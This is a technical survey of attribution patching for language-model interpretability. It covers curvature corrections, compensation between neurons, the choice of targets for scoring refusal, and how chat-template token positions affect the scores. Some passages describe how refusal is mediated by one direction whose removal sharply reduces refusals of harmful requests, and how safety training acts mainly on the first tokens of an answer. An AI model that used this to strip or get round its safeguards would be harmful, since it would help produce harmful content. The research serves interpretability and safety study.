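The second derivative measures curvature, or how fast the gradient changes. For a component made of several numbers, such as an attention head, the first term becomes ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The remainder grows at most with the cube of δ's size, provided the curvature changes smoothly along the way.

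A full Hessian would be expensive to build, but the correction only needs its product with δ:

1. Run the model and compute the gradient, keeping a record of the calculation.
2. Multiply the gradient by δ. This gives the ordinary estimate, a single number.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to the activation. The result is Hδ, the Hessian-vector product.
4. Multiply Hδ by δ, halve the result and add it to the ordinary estimate.

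On Pythia-410M, this took 2.8 times as long as plain scoring.

Suppose m = a³ and the activation goes from 1 to 2. The true change is 8 − 1 = 7. The gradient at 1 is 3, so the ordinary estimate is 3. The second derivative at 1 is 6, so the correction adds ½ × 6 = 3 and brings the estimate to 6. Splitting the change into two equal steps and recomputing both derivatives at the start of each gives 2.25 + 4.5 = 6.75. The error falls from 1 to 0.25, consistent with Zhang and Wang's proof that the error bound shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

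They also use the correction to flag estimates that may be wrong. Their reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the ordinary estimate. A score near 0 suggests the estimate is sound, while a score near 1, as in the a³ example, means the error may be as large as the estimate. In a test on 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of them. These included 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

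Detecting an error is easier than correcting it. In the saturated attention example, the ordinary estimate is −0.007 and the correction is −0.029, so the reliability score is 4, which clearly warns that the estimate is unreliable. But the corrected estimate is −0.036, while the true change is −0.73. The curvature at a nearly flat point contains little information about a steep drop further along. Estimating the change over several smaller steps would help, and so would patching the component.

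### Gains and costs for attention heads

Zhang and Wang's main results are for attention heads. They report the average error for the five heads with the largest measured effects on each prompt, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. For Llama 3.1 8B on sentences like Nanda's about John and Mary, the error fell from 19.78% to 8.42% with one correction and to 3.54% with five steps. On a task where the model completes a range of years, it fell from 19.51% to 7.75% with one correction and to 6.51% with five steps.

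The error was much harder to reduce when the task was completing facts. For Llama, it fell only from 53.19% to 50.50%, and to 48.69% with five steps. On the same task in Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients left an error of 40.57%, almost the same as the five-step correction did. Integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of steps increases, so ten steps may have been too few, or something other than curvature may account for much of the error.

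A single correction can also make the estimates worse. For Pythia-410M on the John and Mary task, it raised the error from 22.34% to 47.48% because the activations changed so much that the remainder outweighed the correction. Five steps lowered the error to 18.03%.

For the larger models, a single correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days on Llama, because it needs ten backward passes for each of 1,024 heads on every prompt. They attribute the saving to computing one Hessian-vector product for all the heads together. This shared product also includes interactions between heads, whereas activation patching changes one head at a time. Correcting each head in isolation would require a separate product for each.

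These errors can change which components a researcher studies. In GPT-2 Small, a head known to detect repeated names ranks 7th by its measured effect of 0.765 but 27th by its gradient estimate of 0.174. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold.

### Why neurons need less correction

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the network downstream of the component, not to the component's own nonlinearity. For neurons read before the nonlinearity, they found that the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with the activation function's curvature alone gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

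This comparison has a weakness, however. Let z be the neuron's input and f its activation function, so that a = f(z). The chain rule gives

d²m/dz² = f″(z) × dm/da + f′(z)² × d²m/da²

The first term comes from the neuron's own nonlinearity and the second from the network downstream. The local correction that Zhang and Wang describe uses f″(z) without multiplying it by dm/da, so its scale is wrong. This error could cause both the huge errors and the weak correlation, even if the neuron's own nonlinearity mattered a lot.

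Their other measurements suggest that it does. The table gives the median relative error before and after one correction.

| Component | Model | Gradient estimate | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neurons before the nonlinearity | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neurons after the nonlinearity | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neurons before the nonlinearity | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% |
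| Neurons after the nonlinearity | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% |

Patching a neuron just before its nonlinearity has the same effect as patching it just after, and the rest of the network is identical. But the typical error is about 35% before the nonlinearity and 4% to 6% after it, so most of the extra error seems to come from the neuron's own nonlinearity. The downstream explanation fits attention heads better, because a head's output enters the residual stream through a linear step.

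Zhang and Wang conclude that plain attribution patching is enough for scoring neurons after the nonlinearity, as Arora and colleagues did. But Zhang and Wang tested neurons in models without gated MLPs, and a few badly misjudged neurons may barely change a median.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) extended the tests to gated models in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They patched every neuron in three layers of Gemma-2-9B, one at a time, on three tasks. The total error of the gradient estimates was between 1.4% and 1.8% of the total measured effect. Hessian corrections for 256 high-scoring neurons per layer reduced this only to between 1.0% and 1.8%, and took about 19 seconds per layer instead of 0.3. Integrated gradients with eight points did about as well in 147 seconds, longer than it took to patch every neuron in the layer.

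### When other components compensate

A neuron can look unimportant even when its score exactly predicts the effect of removing it. Suppose m = min(a + b, 1), where a and b are the activations of two neurons and both equal 1. Both gradients are zero, so both scores are zero, and setting either activation to zero leaves m at 1. Setting both to zero lowers m to 0, so the model's dependence on these neurons shows up only when they are removed together.

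In real models, later components often make up part of the effect lost when an earlier one is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how knocking out one attention layer caused another to increase its effect, and raises the question of which layer is responsible for the output. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour when they replaced the outputs of single attention heads with outputs from unrelated text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

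Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of this repair to normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies what is left. Another part comes from a small set of neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and cancel less when that output is removed. The amount of repair varied widely between tokens, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

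*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied compensation for the loss of single neurons in four chat models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. Many later units, including neurons, already opposed these main neurons in the unaltered model, and ablating the main neurons simply removed that opposition. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in the main neurons along a scale where +1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation on a matched statement with the opposite verdict, and 0 is the midpoint. Between −1 and +1, the contributions of 68 of 81 later units changed roughly linearly with the signal.

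A gradient can capture a straight-line response, so in this range the score should already include the compensation. A low score correctly predicts a small total effect, even if the neuron itself strongly promotes the answer. Outside the range, the response levels off and the prediction becomes less reliable. Zero ablation can take a neuron far outside the range. In the invented example, neuron A had an activation of 4 on the harmful request and 3.8 on the harmless one, so setting it to zero is a dose of −39.

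### Shortlist, then intervene

Because the score takes little computation and usually ranks neurons well, these studies use it to decide what to measure. Syed and colleagues recovered circuits better when they pruned the model with gradient scores and then ran ACDC on what remained. Zhang and Wang use their extra computation on components with a poor reliability score. On GPT-2 Small, this achieved 97% of the gain from correcting every head with 28% of the computation.

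Measuring the effects of the highest-scoring neurons removes false positives, but it misses neurons that have large effects despite their low scores. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random subsets of the remaining neurons. They compare the subsets that contain a given neuron with those that don't, which gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect they might have missed.

Zhang and colleagues also measure some lower-ranked neurons. Of 256 measurements per layer, they use 64 on a sample from the whole ranking and the other 192 on the highest-scoring neurons outside that sample. They then shift the estimate for every unmeasured neuron by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the highest-scoring neurons. The sample has to cover the whole ranking, because shifting by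 the median error of the top neurons usually made the estimates worse. The shift made little difference to finding the most important neurons, since both approaches identified almost all of the ten largest effects.

The working rule is to shortlist neurons by score and then ablate or patch them. Because neurons can be redundant, the interventions need to cover groups as well as single neurons. Comparing the results with those for randomly chosen neurons shows whether the shortlist does better than chance.

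## Choosing the output to score: the case of refusal phrases

Both the shortlist of neurons and the interventions that check it depend on the target. Verb agreement had an obvious target, but refusal is a property of a whole answer. A model can apologise, change the subject or help with half of a request, and the surest way to tell which it has done is to read the finished answer. But that judgement has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in one neuron usually leaves every word of the answer unchanged.

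Researchers therefore differentiate something smoother that tends to accompany refusal, such as the probability of a word that often opens a refusal, the gap between that word and one that opens a helpful answer, the loss on a prewritten refusal, or a quantity inside the model. The choice can change which neurons rank highest.

### Refusal as the odds of one word

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, needed a quick way to estimate whether a chat model was about to refuse. They noticed that each model begins most of its refusals with one of a few phrases. For each model family they chose a set of refusal tokens and added up the probabilities of those tokens at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. If p is that total, their refusal metric is the log-odds:

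refusal metric = log(p / (1 − p))

The metric is 0 when p, the total probability of the refusal tokens, is 0.5. It is about 4.6 when p is 0.99 and about −4.6 when p is 0.01. Arditi and colleagues preferred it to p because it spreads out values of p close to 0 and 1.

The token sets are tiny. For Llama 3 and Gemma the set is the single token "I", which stands for "I cannot". For Qwen it is "I" and "As", from "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues used the metric to filter prompts and to compare interventions, not to score neurons, but it is a smooth function of the logits and so it has a gradient. With one refusal token r, and z for a token's logit, it can be rewritten as

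refusal metric = z(r) − log(sum of exp(z) over all other tokens)

The second term depends mainly on the most likely alternatives, so a neuron can score well either by raising "I" or by lowering those alternatives.

### How the formula changes the ranking

Some studies use p or log p instead of the log-odds, and the three are closely related. Call the log-odds L. Differentiating L with respect to p gives 1/p + 1/(1 − p), which equals 1/(p(1 − p)). By the chain rule, for any activation a,

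dp/da = p(1 − p) × dL/da

d(log p)/da = (1 − p) × dL/da

On a single prompt, p is the same for every neuron. Switching from one formula to another multiplies all the scores by the same positive number, so the ranking stays the same. (This holds for the plain score. Integrated gradients averages over a path along which p changes, so its rankings can differ even on one prompt.)

Averaging over prompts breaks the equivalence, because p differs between prompts. The table shows how much weight a prompt gets under each target, relative to its weight under the log-odds.

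| Refusal probability | Log-odds | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

Suppose we average scores over two prompts, one with p = 0.99 and the other with p = 0.5. Neuron X has log-odds scores of 3 and 0, and neuron Y has 0 and 1. On log-odds, X ranks higher, with an average of 1.5 to Y's 0.5. On log-probability, Y ranks higher, because X's average is 3 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.015 and Y's is 1 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. Y also ranks higher on plain probability, with 0.125 to X's 0.015 or so. Mozer and Smolensky's two hidden units swapped ranks for much the same reason when the error measure changed.

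This matters for refusal because a well-trained chat model is nearly certain to refuse a blatantly harmful request. Under log-probability, a prompt with p = 0.99 gets ten times the weight of one with p = 0.999, although the model will refuse both. The few prompts that the model is less likely to refuse can therefore determine the whole ranking.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured how much the factor of 1 − p can matter in a related problem, finding the training documents that taught a model a fact. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents were right. A document's score averages over its tokens, and the usual loss, −log p, shrinks the contribution of any token the model predicts confidently, including tokens that state the fact. In one test, the method recovered 1% of the right documents with this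 loss and 35% with log-odds. It recovered 100% when they also kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. The gain may be a different size when ranking neurons, but the same factor of 1 − p applies.

A drawback of log-odds is that it can give a lot of weight to changes that barely affect what the model does. Moving p from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the log-odds by about 2.3, as much as moving it from 0.5 to 0.91, which takes refusal from an even chance to very likely. Plain probability gives most weight to borderline prompts, so it suits a researcher who wants to know what makes the model refuse or comply in those cases. Log-odds is better for finding the neurons that support refusal on clearly harmful requests, since the other two give those prompts almost no weight.

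### Refusal against one alternative

Scoring a logit difference, such as the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Here", can change the neuron ranking even on a single prompt, because it compares "I" only with "Here". The log-odds compares "I" with every other token, weighting each by its probability. A contrastive refusal margin compares several refusal openings with several compliance openings.

Suppose the model gives "I" a probability of 0.5, "Sure" 0.4 and "Here" 0.1. One neuron lowers the logit of "Sure" by 1, and another lowers the logit of "Here" by 1. If the target is the log-odds of "I", the first neuron scores 0.8 and the second 0.2, because "Sure" holds 80% of the probability that doesn't go to "I". If the target is the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Here", the scores are 0 and 1. This target misses the neuron that suppresses the likelier helpful answer because the researcher compared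 "I" with "Here" instead of "Sure".

Scoring the refusal token's logit alone is riskier still because it credits neurons that raise every logit equally, as the sum of the five highest logits did in the capitals task. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) applies gradient times activation to this target in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, whose MLP blocks consist of many smaller networks, called experts, only some of which run on each token. In layer 18, the experts together scored +9.5 and attention scored −8.9, while all other layers scored near zero. These two scores nearly cancel, and they may partly reflect shifts shared by all the logits, which subtracting a comparison logit would have removed.

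### How well a phrase stands in for a refusal

A better formula doesn't help if it scores the wrong words. "I" can begin both a refusal ("I cannot help with that") and an agreement ("I'd be happy to"). Arditi and colleagues found that "I" was among Gemma 2B's ten most likely first tokens even on harmless instructions, although it was far less likely than "Sure".

A longer phrase removes some of this ambiguity. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used the log-probability of "I can't" as a proxy for refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The phrase is three tokens long, and they combined two versions of it because the apostrophe has two forms in Unicode. To check the proxy, they had the model answer 11,000 prompts and labelled each full answer using a language model and human review, which showed that the model had refused 3,516 of the prompts.

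"I can't" covered about 88% of the refusals, but its log-probability predicted refusal with an AUROC of only 0.764. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one (random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1), so the log-probability put nearly a quarter of these pairs in the wrong order.

The averages agree much better. On harmful prompts, the mean probability of "I can't" was 63.1%, and the model refused 62.7% of the harmful prompts in the full dataset. So a target can give nearly the right refusal rate and still be unreliable on individual prompts, which are what the gradient is computed on. The missing 12% also matters, because Habibi and colleagues counted redirections, partial refusals and corrections as refusals. A neuron that supports only these responses could have a large effect on the model's behaviour but a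 score close to zero.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues had a worse problem with a single-token target in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They scored sparse-autoencoder features rather than neurons, in chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their target compared the probability of "I" with that of another first token. To find the other token, they removed the refusal direction from the model's internal state on the same harmful prompt and took the first token of the resulting answer. This also gave them comparison activations, so they didn't need a second prompt of the same length.

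When they scored every feature, the top ones in Gemma often concerned "creativity" or "programming syntax", which have no obvious connection with harm or refusal. They attribute this to the choice of target. The scores depend entirely on the distance between two output tokens, so any feature that separates those tokens can score well. For example, if the steered answer begins with "Here", a feature that helps introduce a list may score highly.

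To remedy this, they kept only the ten features per layer whose directions were closest to the refusal direction, then ranked those by gradient score. Intervening on the resulting features changed refusal much more than intervening on features picked by the gradient score alone. Closeness to the refusal direction was enough by itself to find effective features in Llama but not in Gemma, where the gradient score also helped.

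Attribution patching can be applied to behaviours that span many tokens, because its formula accepts any differentiable number, including one computed over a whole sentence. Yeo and colleagues conclude that the method works for single-token outputs but struggles with longer behaviours, but the failure came from using a target that covered only one token. The probability of that first token, "I", does depend on what the model has detected in the request. When they suppressed features specific to one kind of harm, it fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for much larger random sets of features. The problem with using it as the target is that it also depends on other things.

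### Why the first tokens carry so much

Safety training seems to act mainly on the opening of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

Qi and colleagues then compared each chat model with its base model, the version before safety training. They gave both models the same harmful answers and measured how far apart the models' predictions were at each token. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later on.

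A second experiment explains why such a small change is enough. When the Llama base model wrote the whole answer itself, it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. These models had no refusal training, but they had been trained on a great deal of text, and text that begins that way rarely goes on to give instructions.

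Most of the rest of a refusal is therefore ordinary language. After the opening, neurons that the model already had before safety training can complete the sentence. This is a good reason to choose a target at the start of the answer, where the model could still either refuse or help.

The start isn't always the first token, however. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) looks at answers like "I'm sorry, but I can't". In the ten it shows token by token, "sorry" is the third token, and the word that begins the actual refusal, such as "cannot", is the seventh. If a model also starts helpful answers with "I'm", as in "I'm happy to help", the third token separates refusals from helpful answers better than the first. By the seventh, whether the model will refuse is mostly settled. A sensible target would be the first token where the model's refusals and helpful answers differ, which has to be checked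 for each model.

Newer training methods may also weaken the case for scoring early tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with DPO, a standard way of training on preferred and rejected answers. Between tokens 20 and 100 of unsafe answers, the average suppression of the unsafe text was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged method. In a model like that, scoring only the opening tokens would miss neurons that suppress harmful text later in the answer.

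### The loss on a whole scripted refusal

An obvious way to cover more of the answer is to write out a refusal, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", and differentiate the model's loss on all of it. The log-probability of a phrase is a sum with one term per token:

log p(phrase) = log p(first token) + log p(second token, given the first) + …

Each term assumes that the model has already written the earlier words. The term for "request" therefore measures how well the model completes "I cannot fulfill your", when it has already begun to refuse. This term would raise the score of a neuron that helps complete polite stock phrases, even if the neuron has nothing to do with harm.

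The weights from the earlier derivation apply here token by token, and they can make matters worse. Imagine a model that usually refuses with "I can't help with that". On the scripted phrase it might give these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Weight in log-probability (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| cannot | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| fulfill | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| your | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| request | 0.98 | 0.02 |

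"Cannot" and "fulfill" hold 90% of the total weight, while "I", the token that determines whether the model refuses, holds 3%. If a neuron's log-odds scores are of similar size at every token, its ranking therefore mostly reflects whether it favours "cannot" over "can't" and "fulfill" over "help". Using log-odds at each token would weight all five equally. This would raise the weight of "I", but also of "your" and "request", the two most routine words in the phrase. So log-odds, which works better across prompts, can work worse across the tokens of a phrase.

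A scripted phrase can also put the words in the wrong place. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small model to produce the made-up word "QZXBT" in response to a trigger, then built two targets from the gradient of producing that word. One used the word where it occurred in the model's own answers, and the other placed it at the start of a reply. Nautiyal compared both with the gradient of the word in real answers, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Over three training runs, the target from the model's own answers scored 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30, while the target with the word at the start scored −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. The experiment concerned training data and a single nonsense word, so it is only indirect evidence about refusal, but it is a reason to take phrases from the model's own refusals instead of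 inventing them.

### Scoring the refusal direction instead of words

These targets all depend on vocabulary, but a target can also come from the residual stream, at a layer where the output words may not yet be determined. Arditi and colleagues averaged the residual stream over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a refusal direction. In 13 chat models, adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it sharply reduced their refusals of harmful ones.

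The target is the projection r · x, where r is this direction scaled to length 1 and x is the residual stream at a chosen layer and position. The projection measures how far the model's state lies along the refusal direction. This target needs no phrase list, and because it is linear in x, it doesn't flatten out when the model is already certain to refuse.

The score is also easy to interpret. If a neuron with activation a and down-projection column w acts directly on x, its score against zero is

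a × (r · w)

which is the amount that the neuron adds along the refusal direction. Neurons in earlier layers or at earlier positions also get credit for what later layers do with their output. Neurons after the chosen layer get exactly zero, because they cannot affect x. The projection thus leaves out the late components that *Decided Upstream, Written Late* finds with a refusal-token logit. One target favours components that write the words of a refusal, and the other is limited to those that act before them.

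Researchers tried the projection on the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, using the refusal direction from layer 15 at the final token of the prompt. To see which early features would push the model toward refusal, they computed the gradient of the projection with respect to the residual stream at layer 5, compared it with the directions of sparse-autoencoder features, and summed the results over all the prompt's tokens.

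They wrote three prompts that the model answered but came close to refusing. One asked for a strategy for hugging someone. The features that pushed hardest toward refusal concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination, and those that pushed hardest against it concerned greetings and farewells. The top features for a question about a laboratory experiment with bacteria included ones for infectious disease and death, and those for a question about getting paid by a client included ones for scams.

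The researchers then added single features to the model's state while it read the prompt. The model refused and gave reasons that matched the feature. When they added "infectious disease" during the bacteria question, for example, it warned about creating a dangerous pathogen. Randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on the projection. The list of features is far more sensible than one containing "creativity" and "programming syntax", and Yeo and colleagues cite the work as finding harmful features directly upstream of the refusal direction.

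This experiment is limited as evidence about gradient-times-activation scoring in two ways. First, it ranked features by the gradient without the activation, so it found features that would cause a refusal if they were active. Because the model was answering these prompts, some of the top features may have been inactive, and multiplying by their zero activation would have removed them from the list. Second, the researchers called their prompts very cherry-picked and expected less interpretable results for prompts far from the border. Plainly harmful requests, which most studies of refusal use, are usually far from it.

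### Which refusal direction?

To use the projection, researchers have to choose a direction instead of words. Arditi and colleagues compute a candidate direction for each pairing of a layer with a formatting token after the user's request, so a model with 30 layers and five such tokens has 150 candidates. They discard candidates from the last fifth of the layers, those that fail to induce refusal on harmless requests, and those whose removal changes the answers to harmless requests too much. They then pick the remaining direction whose removal most reduces refusal on harmful requests.

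They measure refusal at this step with the refusal metric, the log-odds of tokens such as "I". The choice of projection therefore still depends on the words it was supposed to avoid. This dependence is weaker than before, because the metric is used only to choose among candidates and not to compute the gradient, but a poor token set could still lead to a poor direction.

Results from Habibi and colleagues illustrate why the selection step is necessary. In their Llama model, the directions from layers 8 and 10 separated harmful from harmless prompts about equally well. Adding the layer 10 direction to harmless prompts caused refusals 93.8% of the time, while adding the layer 8 direction never did. The test used only 16 validation prompts, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. A researcher who chose a direction only by how well it separated the prompts could end up ranking neurons that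 respond to harmful prompts but don't make the model refuse.

Papers also define the direction differently. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* the model answered more than a third of the harmful prompts, so "harmful minus harmless" differs from "refused minus answered". *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) uses the second contrast. It compares prompts the model refuses at least 80% of the time with prompts it complies with at least 80% of the time, and drops the rest. *EmoRSS* (2026) takes the direction from a logistic regression trained to tell refusals from answers. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) computes one version from the end of the prompt and another from the model's whole chain of reasoning.

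Refusal may not have a single correct direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests that lack necessary information and of tasks the model cannot perform. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and also more harmless ones. The directions differed most in the style of refusal they produced.

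The 11 directions may be nearly interchangeable for steering, but they aren't for ranking neurons. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a neuron whose column lies along the first has a direct score half as large on the second. A neuron whose column is perpendicular to the first scores zero on it, but its column can have a cosine similarity of up to 0.87 with the second. The two targets could therefore produce quite different lists of neurons, even though adding either direction makes the model refuse. Removing directions also showed differences that adding them had not. After Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

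The number of directions that matter may depend on the wording of the training data. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) found that in OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, the loss on the first token of a refusal changes the model's internal state partly along its refusal direction. This suggests that the projection and the first-token target are not fully independent, because training on stock openings may have helped create the direction.

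Labunets then fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse the same 40 chemistry questions, with each copy's refusals starting with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. Labunets computed the stable rank of the resulting internal changes, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is 1 when every prompt shifts the model's state along the same line, and it grows as the shifts spread over more directions. More varied openings gave a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction reduced refusals by less, even among copies with similar refusal rates. In a model trained on varied openings, both kinds of target would capture less of the behaviour, because the log-odds of "I" would miss refusals that open with other words, and one projection would miss neurons that promote refusal along other directions.

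## Choosing the token positions: the chat template

The target fixes the position where the model makes its prediction, but the researcher still has to choose where to read the activations. In a chat prompt, the tokens just before the answer are formatting, and a high score there can be hard to interpret.

### Which neurons the gradient can reach

Let T be the position whose logits define the target. A neuron in the last layer adds its output to the residual stream at its own position. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after that, and both work on each position separately. A last-layer neuron therefore cannot change the target from any position other than T, so its gradient there is exactly zero.

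A neuron one layer earlier can also affect T from an earlier position, because the last layer's attention can carry its output to T. Neurons in that layer and all the layers before it can have nonzero gradients at any position from which attention can carry information to T. Gradients are always zero at positions after T, because attention never moves information from later positions to earlier ones.

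These limits affect the rankings. For verb agreement, the high-scoring neurons at the last token were mostly in the final layers, while those at the noun were mostly in the middle layers. The architecture prevents last-layer neurons from scoring at the noun, but the rest of the pattern is a finding about the model.

A target of several words has several predicting positions. If the target is "I cannot", the model predicts "I" at position T and "cannot" at T + 1, where "I" is part of the input. The logits at a word's own position predict the word after it, so using them to score the word itself is an easy mistake.

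### A prompt for Llama 3

The table shows a harmless example request from *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025), formatted for Llama 3 chat models.

| Position | Counted from the end | Token | Part of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | marker for the start of the text | opening |
| 2 | −19 | marker that opens a role header | opening |
| 3 | −18 | "user" | opening |
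| 4 | −17 | marker that closes the header | opening |
| 5 | −16 | two line breaks | opening |
| 6 to 14 | −15 to −7 | "Des", "ri", "be", "the", "different", "types", "of", "green", "tea" | request |
| 15 | −6 | "." | request |
| 16 | −5 | marker that ends the user's turn | post-instruction |
| 17 | −4 | marker that opens a role header | post-instruction |
| 18 | −3 | "assistant" | post-instruction |
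| 19 | −2 | marker that closes the header | post-instruction |
| 20 | −1 | two line breaks | post-instruction |

The five post-instruction tokens come between the request and the answer. The model predicts the first word of the answer at position 20, so T is 20 for a refusal target.

The request comes after the opening tokens, so it cannot affect the activations there. Every neuron therefore has the same activations at these tokens on any two prompts with the same opening. The scores there must be zero when the baseline is a matched prompt, which is a useful check on the code, but they can be large when the baseline is zero.

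The post-instruction tokens come after the request, so attention can carry information about the request to them. But one of them, "assistant", is the same word in every prompt. A neuron that responds to it in the same way whatever the user asks can score highly against a baseline of zero, but it scores 0 against a matched request. If everything else matches, any difference in a neuron's activation at "assistant" between two requests must come from the requests. Leong and colleagues therefore paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens.

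### When the last token moves

Many studies read activations at "the last token", but this is a different token in different model families.

| Model family | Last token | Second to last | Third to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | two line breaks | marker that closes the header | "assistant" |
| Gemma 2 and 3 | line break | "model" | marker that opens the turn |
| Qwen 2.5 | line break | "assistant" | marker that opens the turn |

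The second-to-last token of the prompt is the role name in Gemma and Qwen, but a formatting marker in Llama 3. Llama 2 has no role name here, and its prompts end with a mark that closes the instruction. Researchers comparing model families should therefore choose tokens by function, such as "the role name before the answer", and print them to check that they are the right ones.

Even within one model, the last token depends on how the researcher builds the prompt. Formatting software often adds the header for the answer only if the researcher turns that option on. Without the header, a Llama 3 prompt ends at the marker that closes the user's turn. The model normally predicts another marker next, so the log-odds of "I" there have little to do with refusal.

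A system prompt, which is text the developer puts before the conversation, shifts every later token to the right. Position 15 might then be a word in the system prompt, while −6 would still be the full stop after "tea". Gemma 3's template puts the system text inside the user's turn, so averaging over "the user's tokens" would include it. Counting from the end keeps the positions aligned, but the activations at those positions can still change because the final tokens can attend to the system prompt.

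In a prefilled answer, the researcher writes the first words and the model continues from there, as with "Answer:" in the state capitals task. The last token is then the end of the prefilled text. If that text already commits the model to helping or refusing, a target at this position no longer measures that choice.

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer. At the last token of the prompt, the model is therefore predicting the first word of its reasoning, which may be "Okay" whether or not it goes on to refuse. To score the answer, the researcher has to let the model write its reasoning, keep that text in the input, and take the target after the marker that closes the reasoning. Qwen3's prompt can end in two ways, because the model has a setting that turns reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning block before the answer.

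The gradient also misses part of what neurons do during reasoning. It passes through the activations at each reasoning token, but treats the choice of tokens as fixed. If a neuron makes the model write "this could hurt someone", and those words lead the model to refuse, the neuron's score doesn't include its role in producing those words.

### Peaks at the turn boundaries

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) maps gradient scores over a whole chat prompt. The study tests whether a model can report a change to its own internal state. The researchers added a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to the residual stream of Gemma3-27B, a 62-layer chat model from Google, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. When they added the vector at layer 37, the model reported a thought in 38.2% of trials on average over 500 concepts, and it never did so in trials without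 an injection.

The prompt is a short conversation. The user explains the experiment, the model replies "Ok." and the user asks about the current trial. The researchers used the loss on a whole scripted answer as the target, which has the same drawbacks as it did for refusal. When a concept was injected, the script was "Yes, I detect an injected thought about the word", followed by the concept. Otherwise, it was "No, I do not detect an injected thought."

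The researchers computed scores for 400 concepts, with two trial numbers, three injection layers (30, 40 and 50) and four injection strengths. That makes 9,600 combinations, but they report 19,200 trials. One control trial for each combination would explain the difference. They averaged the results into maps with a score for each token and layer. The maps cover the residual stream, attention and the outputs of whole MLP blocks, but not single neurons.

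Role names at the boundaries between turns had strong scores in the middle and late layers. The paper lists "model" at position 106, "user" at 113 and "model" at 139. Gemma's template adds a line break after the last "model", so the prompt ends at position 140, where the model predicts the first word of its answer. A researcher who scored only that position would miss all three peaks.

A peak like this may occur where attention gathers information for later tokens to use. It may also be an effect of formatting. The word "model" marks whose turn comes next, so disturbing it could change the answer to any question.

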